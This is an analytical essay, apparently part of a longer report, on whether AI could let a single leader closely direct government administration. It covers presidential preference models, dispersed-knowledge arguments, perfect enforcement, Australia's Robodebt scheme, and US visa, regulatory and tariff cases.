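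Japan has gone further in giving staff AI agents. Its Digital Agency added an agent to Gennai, a platform available to about 180,000 civil servants, according to UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, which relied on The Japan Times. After an official uploads a recording of a meeting, the agent can write and translate the minutes without a further prompt. It can also summarise minutes and distribute them among departments. The platform has about 40 applications, including tools for searching old parliamentary speeches and researching laws and regulations. The agency also plans a library in which experienced staff record how they prepare ministers' answers, including what particular legislators care about.

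Most of this is paperwork around decisions that people still make. It supports the premise that AI could do officials' work, for a limited range of tasks, but it is little evidence that a government could do without their consent. The planned library comes closer to such evidence, because a minister depends less on an experienced official when that official's methods are available to everyone. The figure of 180,000 counts everyone who can open the platform, whether or not they use it.

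Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect such change to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that people and organisations take much longer to adopt AI than developers take to improve it, because adopting it requires changing how they work. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that governments adopt software slowly and will probably lag behind private firms. Forethought stresses how fast the technology improves, and notes that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible that AI will surpass human experts by 2030 or 2035. Both views could be right, since a model might be able to do an analyst's job years before any ministry lets it.

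Slow adoption offers less protection against a leader who wants control more than good administration. Such a leader can tolerate errors that a careful agency would spend years removing, much as the president accepted a cruder steel tariff when he ended the exemptions. Once a platform is in place, changes can also reach its users quickly, as when Japan's Digital Agency added AI agents to a system that its civil servants already had. In the United States, some of the people best placed to slow such a change are chief information officers and other technology officials, and the June order removed job protection from several of them.

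## Whether one leader could direct a whole administration through AI

Close direction of an administration, the second premise of the argument, requires more than obedience. Even if officials never refused an order, the leader would still have to decide what to order. In each case, somebody must know what the leader wants, and somebody must know enough about the case to act on it.

Leaders delegate because they lack the time and knowledge to make every decision themselves. A president who spent one minute on each of a million decisions, working ten hours every day, would need more than four and a half years, which is longer than a four-year term. Even with more time, the president would not know which marsh floods in spring or which mill can produce a particular finish.

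In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether AI could overcome these limits. Rozenshtein said that officials write a memo together and settle the matter at their own level if they can. Otherwise it goes to more senior committees, and occasionally to the president. He guessed that 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as a benefit claim or an import fee.

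### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy would bring the president's wishes down to those cases. From his lecture and the conversation with Goldsmith, it would work roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders, signing statements and social media posts, with more weight on recent ones.
2. The White House connects the model to the agencies' paperwork, where it screens memos, meeting agendas and recommendations.
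3. Officials must clear a decision with the model before they can put it into effect.
4. If the president has never expressed a view on the subject, the model infers one from his views on related subjects.
5. White House staff regularly show the president a few recent decisions and use his reactions to correct the model.

Suppose an official in a regional office drafts a decision refusing a permit because a new access road would drain a wetland. The model compares the draft with what the president has said about energy and returns it as inconsistent with his priorities. The official rewrites it, and the president never hears about the road. Wetlands permits are one of Rozenshtein's own examples, along with organic food labels and rural broadband.

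In a simpler version, the model would score the cases itself. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that a model to score every asylum application "would not be rocket science" and that a president could tune it to approve almost nobody or almost everybody. This version is much more plausible because the president could just tell the developers how strict to be, and they would not have to predict his opinion of each applicant.

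The full proxy depends on the president's preferences being stable enough for a model to learn. Goldsmith doubted that they are, and Rozenshtein agreed that Donald Trump's preferences are unstable. For example, a model trained in January 2025 on the record of Trump's first term would have learned to favour the steel exemptions that he abolished a month later. Developers could retrain the model after such a reversal, but until they did, it would apply the old policy everywhere.

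Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. When agencies argue about a proposal, they sometimes bring up facts the president did not know, and he may change his mind. A model trained on his past statements could settle the question before anyone brought up those facts. Rozenshtein replied that whether governments need the deliberation is an empirical question, and that people who claim AI can't do something have often been wrong.

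His better reply was that the proxy should be judged only against the officials who decide now. This is a low standard for obscure subjects, where no political appointee is trying to work out what the president would want. It is still a guess that the model would do better, because an experienced official can read the same speeches and also knows how similar decisions turned out.

Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might train separate models on the preferences of trusted cabinet secretaries, or of experts below them. Rozenshtein agreed that this could strengthen presidential control. That control would probably be more competent but less personal, since decisions would reflect a secretary's judgement in cases where the president's model might have led to a different result.

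By the end of the conversation, Rozenshtein was defending a more modest claim than in the lecture. He said that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal to lawyers, and that he had no strong view about how much further AI could go. Goldsmith found the modest claim much more likely, but remained very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded the point for a system covering the whole government.

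### An adviser in the president's office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argued, against Rozenshtein, that a president would gain more power from information that flows up to him than from copies of his opinions that spread down. DiNapoli's Presidential Model is a single system in the Oval Office that helps the president make decisions.

The president uses the system through a hub connected to several AI agents, each of which draws on its own classified and unclassified data. Developers could build one agent for each department or divide the work by function, with agents for briefings, legal analysis, meeting preparation and arguing against the president's plan. If the president were considering a tariff, the hub might query a Treasury agent about prices, a State Department agent about likely retaliation and a legal agent about which statute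 allows it. The hub would then combine the answers, and the president would decide.

DiNapoli prefers several agents to one because separating them limits the damage from mistakes. If the briefing agent invents a fact about a foreign government, agents with separate data may never see it. Separation also makes it easier to establish which agent did what. But it would not protect the president, because the hub could still pass the invented fact on to him.

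He calls the model inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use AI, and a president would not want to fall behind them. He cites a survey by SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision based on AI advice, and another 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. This is weak evidence about presidents, because SAP sells business software and executives may not do what they tell a survey. Still, some president will probably want such an adviser.

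The law would restrict a president's own use of AI less than it restricts use by the agencies. Most of the current restrictions come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act could require the White House to keep some of the prompts and answers. DiNapoli also asks whether the Constitution would let a president defer to the system so completely that he no longer exercised his own judgement.

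The Presidential Model would do little about the president's shortage of time. If it doubled the number of issues he could follow from 30 to 60, officials would still make nearly all of the million decisions. It would be more useful for finding out what those officials were doing. He could ask which permit offices had refused the most energy projects that year, and who ran them. Today an answer might take weeks and pass through people who don't want to give it. But the model would have access only to what the agencies had recorded, so an official could hide something from the president by leaving it out of the file.

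A president could use both systems. The proxy would apply his wishes to ordinary cases, and the adviser would pick out decisions for him to check.

### Checking 300 decisions

Suppose the proxy makes a million decisions a year. Staff choose 300 at random, and the president finds that all of them match his wishes. If he would reject a share *p* of all the decisions, the chance that 300 random ones include none of those is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, and smaller when *p* is higher. The president can therefore be 95 percent confident that he would reject less than about 1 percent of the decisions. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000, so the proxy could still have made almost 10,000 decisions that he would have rejected.

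The leader would need much more time to be more certain. Checking 300 decisions at five minutes each takes 25 hours. To bring the limit down to 100 departures in a million decisions, he would need to check about 30,000 and find no departures, which would take 2,500 hours.

A president could sample human officials' decisions in the same way. But one model is easier to correct than thousands of officials, so the same 25 hours of checking would give him much more control if AI made the decisions.

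Random checks are bad at finding rare disasters. If ten of the million decisions were catastrophic, the sample would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including even one of them. Staff could send the leader all the cases that looked dangerous and sample only the rest. This would help with large sanctions or major dams, but it could miss decisions whose danger nobody recognised in advance, such as a routine permit for a small drain that ends up flooding a town.

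The same is true of mistakes that the model repeats. If it mishandled a type of case that made up 5 percent of the total, the sample would include about 15 examples and somebody would probably notice. If only 100 of the million cases were of that type, the chance of the sample including even one would be about 3 percent.

Sampling also works badly for preferences the president never formed. He may have no opinion about organic labels until an aide shows him the model's decision with a sensible explanation. He approves it, and the staff record a success. But he might have approved the opposite decision just as readily, in which case he had no preference for the model to follow, and its developers effectively made the policy. Staff could test for this by sometimes showing him the reverse of the model's decision. If he approved most of those too, his approval of the real decisions would be very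 weak evidence that they matched his preferences.

Finally, the president would judge each decision on the facts in the file. If the applicant had exaggerated or the official had missed something, a decision could match the president's wishes perfectly and still have an effect he would not want.

### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central authority could ever have the facts it needs to run an economy. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed that a planning board could run one by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that this assumed away the main difficulty, which is that the relevant information exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of many people. If one mind already had all of it, he argued, the rest would be a problem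 of logic.

Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that may be gone next week. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but have not written it down and may be unable to.

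Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central board as statistics. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Conditions also keep changing, and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that a central planner must therefore react quickly as well as collect information. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the final decisions.

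Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they learn it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Only part of this argument applies to a government. An official who knows that a marsh floods has the same kind of knowledge as Hayek's shipper, but cannot learn from a price how much the rest of the country needs the road or the wetland. Governments coordinate their offices with laws, budgets and instructions from above, which carry much less information than prices. Central direction is therefore more attractive inside a government than in a market economy, even if the centre knows just as little about local conditions.

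### When AI makes centralisation pay

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case. The paper models a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain with two branches. Whoever owns an asset, such as a shop and its ovens, holds the decision rights over it. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

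The parties first agree who will own the assets. Each then chooses how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add across all the orders in which the three could join the business. A manager who could earn something alone gets a larger share, and so has more reason to invest.

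Two numbers determine the result. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both shops together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could realise without headquarters. Let *v* be the extra output from a manager's effort when the manager works with headquarters and one shop. The division rule gives a weight of one sixth to what the two produce together and one half to what the manager could produce alone. The part of the manager's reward that depends on ownership is then:

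- λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both shops, because it can coordinate them but the manager has nothing to fall back on;
- *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers own their shops.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could realise 20 percent of the value alone, for example, the coordination gain would have to exceed 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the shops, so central ownership is certain to produce more when this condition holds, and may do so even when it does not.

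Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge by assuming that each shop is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. If the managers can't transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing in dealing with one manager by also owning the other's shop. Central ownership then only takes away the managers' fallback and weakens their incentives, so the managers should own the shops.

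AI changes this result by making the knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records and learn tacit skills from traces that experts leave behind, such as transcripts of their conversations or recordings of their eye movements. It can also find patterns that no person could have listed, for instance in fraud detection. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge together with the shop, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. They think Walmart's headquarters can now learn such details from its sales data.

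Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people reason consciously at as little as 60 bits per second. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* shops at once, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 shops, with the same local autonomy of 20 percent. If headquarters can handle 20 of them, the coordination gain has to exceed about 6 for central control to be better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a gain of about 1.2 is enough. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted that models could already read between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, and could search much larger collections for relevant material.

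The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against this centralisation. People are still better at some physical and social tasks and at handling rare cases with little data. Local decisions are better when there is no time to consult the centre, and laws may require a human to decide. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, though the decline may not be steady because local decisions may be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

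Their best example of centralised decisions is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain that in the 1980s used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart's headquarters similarly decided what each store would stock. In American retail, the four largest firms' share rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow larger.

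The two companies are fairly good evidence that software can move decisions from a branch to headquarters. The market shares are much weaker evidence, because a firm can double its sales and still let its branches decide. Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. In a more relevant trial in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small online shop. The model made some very bad choices, and the shop made no profit.

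Unlike a café manager, an official can't leave and run a permit office alone, so α is close to zero in the model. Almost any coordination gain would therefore favour the centre, provided the official's knowledge could be transferred. But the gain may be small, because unrelated benefit claims hardly affect each other, whereas neighbouring cafés can share suppliers. The model also measures total output, and a leader may want control even if it makes the administration work worse.

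### Goldfarb's reply

Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI could instead lead to decentralization. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is often already written down in a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

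He also expects AI to spread widely. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, a faster start than computers or the internet had. In one experiment he cites, individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. One person might therefore do the work of a department. He has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms, and says that by the same logic AI could just as well lead to an age of small entrepreneurs.

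Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge held at headquarters could spread outwards, but they think the centre would keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another. So the disagreement is partly about which knowledge is scarcer and partly about how much there is to coordinate. Both probably vary by industry.

Goldfarb's argument is weaker inside a national government. A regional tax office can't leave the tax authority and compete with it, the way a franchisee with good software can leave a chain. The people at the top also decide what the office's software can do. AI might still give a city or an American state with its own legal powers the extra expertise to depend less on the capital.

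### What the centre still could not collect

Several critics think Hayek's main point would still hold even with very capable AI. The AI company Thinking Machines wrote in 2026 that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that anyone who tries to gather that knowledge for a central AI faces the same difficulty. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quoted the passage and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

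A fuller version is *AI won’t fix central planning*, by Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists. The essay, written partly in reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A bank could train a model on such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record. They might include the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake. The essay acknowledges that people once made similar claims about driving, and that self-driving cars now work well, but argues that AI lacks the understanding of people's intentions that a loan meeting requires. A better model might well overcome that objection, but it still couldn't use what nobody recorded.

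Some knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody acts. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 although market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that more data would not have helped, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. But Morita was overruling the rest of his company, so the example supports having many independent firms, any of which can try something odd, more than it supports leaving decisions to local staff.

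A government has fewer rivals to learn from than a company does. If every permit office follows the same AI model, none of them will discover by accident that a different rule works better. The centre could order trials in 50 offices and compare the results, perhaps learning faster than the offices would by themselves, but it would run only the trials that someone at the centre had thought of.

People also misreport information to planners. In the steel cases, much of what the Commerce Department knew about American mills came from the mills that objected to exemptions. An AI system could check such claims against production and customs records. But companies could also use AI to learn which claims the government's system rewards and write their applications accordingly.

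In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two market systems. He warns that his design favoured the planner. It had information on how every sector's inputs fed into the others, which the firms did not use, and about 41 percent of sectors in a typical run had no firm at all. He had also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. In a separate test, participants who exaggerated their reports to the planner ended up worse off. But he had chosen both the kind of exaggeration and the penalty, so the result does not cover other kinds of lies or coordinated lying.

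The last difficulty is keeping up with change. AI could greatly shorten reaction times, since a port can send its records to the capital in seconds. But people respond to being observed and directed. Once importers understand how a system decides, they will change their shipments, and its information about them will be out of date. Acemoglu (2023), an economist, reads Hayek as concerned with adapting to change and creating information at least as much as with calculation, and doubts that even an all-powerful language model could handle such knowledge.

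### Full planning and more centralisation

These objections are mostly about whether AI could make full central planning work. They are fairly convincing, although some depend on guesses about what AI will never learn. They are much weaker against the claim that AI makes it worthwhile to centralise more decisions than today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly defend this second claim, and say that not every decision would move to the centre.

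Readers of the Cosmos Institute essay noticed the gap. One agreed that infinite planning may be impossible but saw "a lot of room for 10xing current central planning". Another said that neither an ant colony nor a human body has a central planner for everything its members or cells do, but that the body is far more centralised. This reader thought AI could move society in that direction.

A leader may also want centralisation that benefits no one else. Acemoglu argues that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s was not caused by a miscalculation. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. Seizing a harvest takes much less knowledge than planning one well, and refusing a company's permits takes much less than judging whether its road will drain a marsh.

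A president could probably use AI to closely direct many routine decisions, if agencies already record the relevant facts and he can express his wishes as a threshold or a simple ranking. Asylum scores and tariff exemptions are plausible examples. For unusual cases, or subjects he has never considered, the AI would have to invent his preferences and might also lack the facts.

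## Enforcing taxes, permits, visas and regulations at home

The third premise, that AI would work on real instruments despite missing information and people who don't cooperate, is most likely to hold at home. A government already has tax returns, benefit files and visa records, and it often controls something the person wants. It can withhold a tax refund or leave a permit unsigned without sending anyone out. Deportation is much harder, because officers have to find and detain people.

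### Perfect enforcement

Legislatures often write laws assuming that most breaches will go unpunished. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties knowing that prosecutors would focus on serious cases and mostly ignore trivial ones. If AI could detect every breach and officials acted on all of them, which he calls perfect enforcement, punishment would become much more severe than Congress intended, without any change in the law.

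Suppose a rule carries a fine of $1,000, and the government catches and fines 2 percent of the people who break it. The expected penalty is $20 (0.02 × $1,000). If AI raises the share caught and fined to 80 percent, the expected penalty becomes $800. To keep it at $20, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $25.

Many people would obey the rule once they expected to pay $800 for breaking it, but the government could still issue more fines in total. With 100,000 breaches a year, the old system would fine 2 percent, or 2,000. If the new system cut breaches by 90 percent, it would fine 80 percent of the remaining 10,000, or 8,000. The number of fines would fall only if breaches fell by more than 97.5 percent.

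In Rozenshtein's main example, a president directs the Department of Homeland Security to build one AI system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and orders officers to act against each of them. The system could find the overstays and decide the cases, but the most laborious stage, arresting and deporting people, would still require officers, detention places and flights. Near-perfect enforcement is much more plausible for a fine that a computer can deduct from a tax refund.

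The US Constitution might not prevent a president from using AI to enforce the law in full. It requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and courts have accepted selective enforcement because no agency can pursue every case. Rozenshtein thinks a president with capable AI could claim that full enforcement is now permitted, and perhaps required.

### The power to spare people

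Few leaders would want to enforce every rule against their own supporters. If the fine for a breach is $1,000, a promise of exemption is worth $20 per breach when the government fines 2 percent of offenders and $800 when it fines 80 percent. At the higher rate, a company that commits 500 such breaches a year would face expected fines of $400,000 instead of $10,000, and would have a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls the exemptions.

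Schneier and Sanders warned in February 2025 that a single instruction could determine whom immigration agencies investigate and detain, or turn a regulator's attention towards or away from any company. They were writing about reported plans and predicting what AI would make possible. A real instruction might look more innocent. For example, an official could raise the threshold for investigating one industry and describe the change as a way to reduce false alarms.

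People who are fined can go to court, but a decision not to fine someone else is hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited resources. Judges might drop this presumption if AI greatly reduced the resources that enforcement takes. Until then, a leader could fine nearly everyone but his friends, with little risk that a court would review the decision to spare them.

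A central system could also make favouritism easier to prove. An inspector who ignores a friend's violation may leave no record of it, whereas software can record every violation it finds and what happened next. An auditor could then check whether the president's donors escaped penalties more often than similar companies. This would work only if the system recorded the cases it dropped and the auditor could see them.

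### From front-line officials to designers

The people who design an enforcement system can gain a great deal of discretion even if no leader intends it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described this already happening in large agencies. In some, the front-line officials who had once judged individual cases had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the most important decision-makers.

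The designers' choices can look purely technical, such as which database the system uses when two conflict, or how many days a person has to answer a letter. A front-line official might give more time to someone who was in hospital, but software with no way to record an illness holds every patient to the original deadline.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, but they asked who would control the designers' discretion and how people with difficult cases could get a fair decision. Their account suggests that automation doesn't necessarily give power to a leader. It reduces the number of people who decide, but a minister may understand the software less well than the manual it replaced.

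The Australian government, for example, uses its Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people receive at home. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, warned in November 2026 that the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors are not allowed to correct its mistakes, even when they notice them, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

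### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid social security benefits, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It was simple automation, not advanced AI, and its central calculation was a division followed by a comparison.

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the department used tax office records that covered longer periods. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explained the method, known as income averaging. The system spread the income in those records evenly over the period and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who did not give enough information owed a debt.

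Averaging annual income across fortnights could create a debt for someone who had reported everything correctly. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and receive benefits in the second half, when she truthfully reports no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If, under a simplified rule, benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would find an overpayment of A$175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. That adds up to A$2,275, though she owed nothing.

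Peter Whiteford, an Australian professor who studies social policy, warned about averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

The scheme also changed who had to prove the debt. Compliance officers had previously talked to recipients, examined their files and asked employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the department's figure or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10 percent penalty, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduced. They often needed bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. The department could have demanded these documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Part of the saving in officials' labour therefore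 came from shifting work to recipients.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Collection was easy because the government could deduct money from later benefits and take it from tax refunds and bank accounts.

Several of the usual checks failed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and an early paper told ministers that legislation would be needed. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

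Two officials also misled people who might have stopped the scheme, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). In 2015, one told staff at another department that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. In 2017, the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

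This supports Bovens and Zouridis's account more than Rozenshtein's. No minister had to choose who would receive a debt notice, and the Cabinet approved a proposal that concealed how the system would calculate debts. The scheme greatly extended the state's reach, but much of the control lay with officials who understood the method and could hide it from their superiors.

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, the month a class action began. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts and promised to cancel them and refund the money, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court approved a further A$112 million in that judgment. The judge thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy,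 and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These led to new claims that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The claims never went to trial, but in June 2026 Beach replaced the earlier settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more. Robodebt was the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) reported that it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

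Advanced AI could have avoided the arithmetic mistake. It could have asked employers for payslips, found that a student worked only in summer, and closed her case without writing to her. But officials chose averaging partly because it was cheap and promised large savings, and they kept using it after lawyers objected. Given the same instructions, a better system might have sent more persuasive letters and answered every complaint with a plausible explanation.

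### American cases since 2025

American officials have announced ambitious uses of AI in these areas, but there is less evidence of what the systems have done. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The department would then cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Officials called the programme "Catch and Revoke".

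The July 2025 trial of *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* in Boston showed how the government had chosen some of its targets. A homeland security official testified that analysts had worked through thousands of names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel. That September, Judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The case is weak evidence about AI because people did so much of the work. But the judge objected to the reason for choosing the names, so his reasoning would also apply if a model had picked them.

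Ordinary database matching affected far more students. In spring 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. They then terminated the official records of thousands of them, which put their right to study in the country in doubt. Some had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offence. Many sued and won temporary court orders, and in late April the government said it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. Courts acted within weeks, but ending Robodebt took four years. The students faced a clear emergency and often had a university to help them, whereas someone with an A$4,000 debt might just pay it.

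In July 2025, the Washington Post described a DOGE presentation about an AI tool that would examine some 200,000 federal regulations and help eliminate about half of them. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, but an employee there said it had made errors. The White House said it had not approved a single plan. This is evidence that the government tried the tool, but not that it repealed 100,000 regulations.

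After selecting a rule to repeal, an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety requirement because the agency had not explained it adequately. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing these explanations, but they could still be wrong.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules only had to be "good enough". A fast first draft does little harm if experts then spend months checking it, but the risk is much greater if the department uses the speed to justify employing fewer experts.

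*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) argued that AI can displace officials even if it is bad at government work, as long as it seems like a plausible substitute until they have gone. It is an opinion piece from the first weeks of DOGE and does not show that this was the plan. But it identifies a weakness in the argument that poor AI performance will protect officials, because a leader may dismiss them before anyone has measured that performance.

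### Fairer enforcement and public resistance

Better enforcement could also make government fairer. An inspector who decides whether to report a violation can ask for a bribe, and a police officer can excuse people who remind him of his own children. Software that treated identical violations the same way would remove some opportunities for bribery and favoritism. Rozenshtein accepts that AI enforcement could be more consistent, accurate and just than human enforcement. It might also help honest companies, which now compete with rivals that break the rules and rarely get caught.

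How much of this benefit remains depends on who can change the system. Removing discretion from 1,000 inspectors prevents them from selling favours, but it doesn't stop a minister who can adjust the software from doing so. Petty corruption could fall while corruption at the top becomes more profitable. Publishing the rules would help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. A bill before the Australian parliament would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them.

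Large errors can also cause enough resistance to end a scheme. Robodebt made the same mistake with hundreds of thousands of people, so they could bring one class action. Suing a thousand officials who had made different mistakes would have been much harder. Because automation applied a common method, the court could declare that method unlawful, and the government then had to cancel the debts based on it.

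But people can resist only if they discover the error. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries' publicly recorded AI failures from 2016 to 2024 and found that governments with greater capacity and more digital administration tended to have fewer of them. Niu suggests that such governments may deal with failures internally before the public sees them. They may also make fewer mistakes, and the data do not show which explanation is right.

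Accurate enforcement could provoke less resistance in court than Robodebt did, even if a leader used it unfairly. The Australian claimants won because the government had no lawful basis for their debts. A company that has broken a permit rule has a much weaker case. It would have to argue that the government ignored the same violation by a competitor, which it may never learn about. Voters might still object if the number of fines rose from 2,000 to 8,000, even if every fine was correct, and a legislature could respond by reducing the penalty. The leader could avoid some of that anger by enforcing the rule fully against a few people and sparing most.

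## Trade policy

Trade policy is a harder test of the third premise than domestic fines or visas, because much of it depends on people the government cannot command. Another country's foreign ministry can reject an offer, and a manufacturer abroad can lie about where it made its goods. But other parts, such as choosing a tariff rate, need hardly any help.

### Five tasks and their limits

| Task | Main limit | What AI could ease |
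|---|---|---|
| Setting rates | Law | Forecasting the effects |
| Granting exemptions | Staff | Reading requests, checking claims, writing reasons |
| Classifying goods | Knowledge of the product | Matching descriptions to codes |
| Catching evasion | Knowledge of what happened abroad, and inspectors | Choosing which shipments to inspect |
| Negotiating with many partners | The other side's consent | Preparing, drafting, keeping offers consistent |

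A president can set a tariff rate with a short order if a statute permits it. AI could forecast the rate's effect on prices faster than economists can, but the president doesn't need a forecast to sign the order.

Exemptions take much more work, as the backlog of steel requests showed. AI could ease this limit more than any other in trade policy, because the work is largely reading firms' submissions and writing replies.

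Customs officers classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international scheme that sorts them into 97 chapters and then into more specific codes. An officer has to know what a product is made of, and sometimes what it is for. Software can suggest a code from a good description, but if the invoice says only "metal parts", someone still has to ask the importer or open the box. Importers also have a reason to describe their goods selectively when one code carries a 25 percent duty and a similar one carries none.

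Catching evasion has the same difficulty on a larger scale. US emergency tariffs collected in 2025 and early 2026 covered more than 53 million customs entries, according to the National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026). Suppose 1 percent of those entries were fraudulent, and a model caught 90 percent of the fraud but also flagged 2 percent of honest entries. It would flag 477,000 fraudulent entries and about 1.05 million honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That could still be a large improvement on random checks. But officers would have to inspect the flagged goods, and the proof that a shipment came from China and not Vietnam may be in a factory they can't enter. India plans to use AI to detect trade fraud, and how much it gains will depend heavily on how many alarms its officers can follow up.

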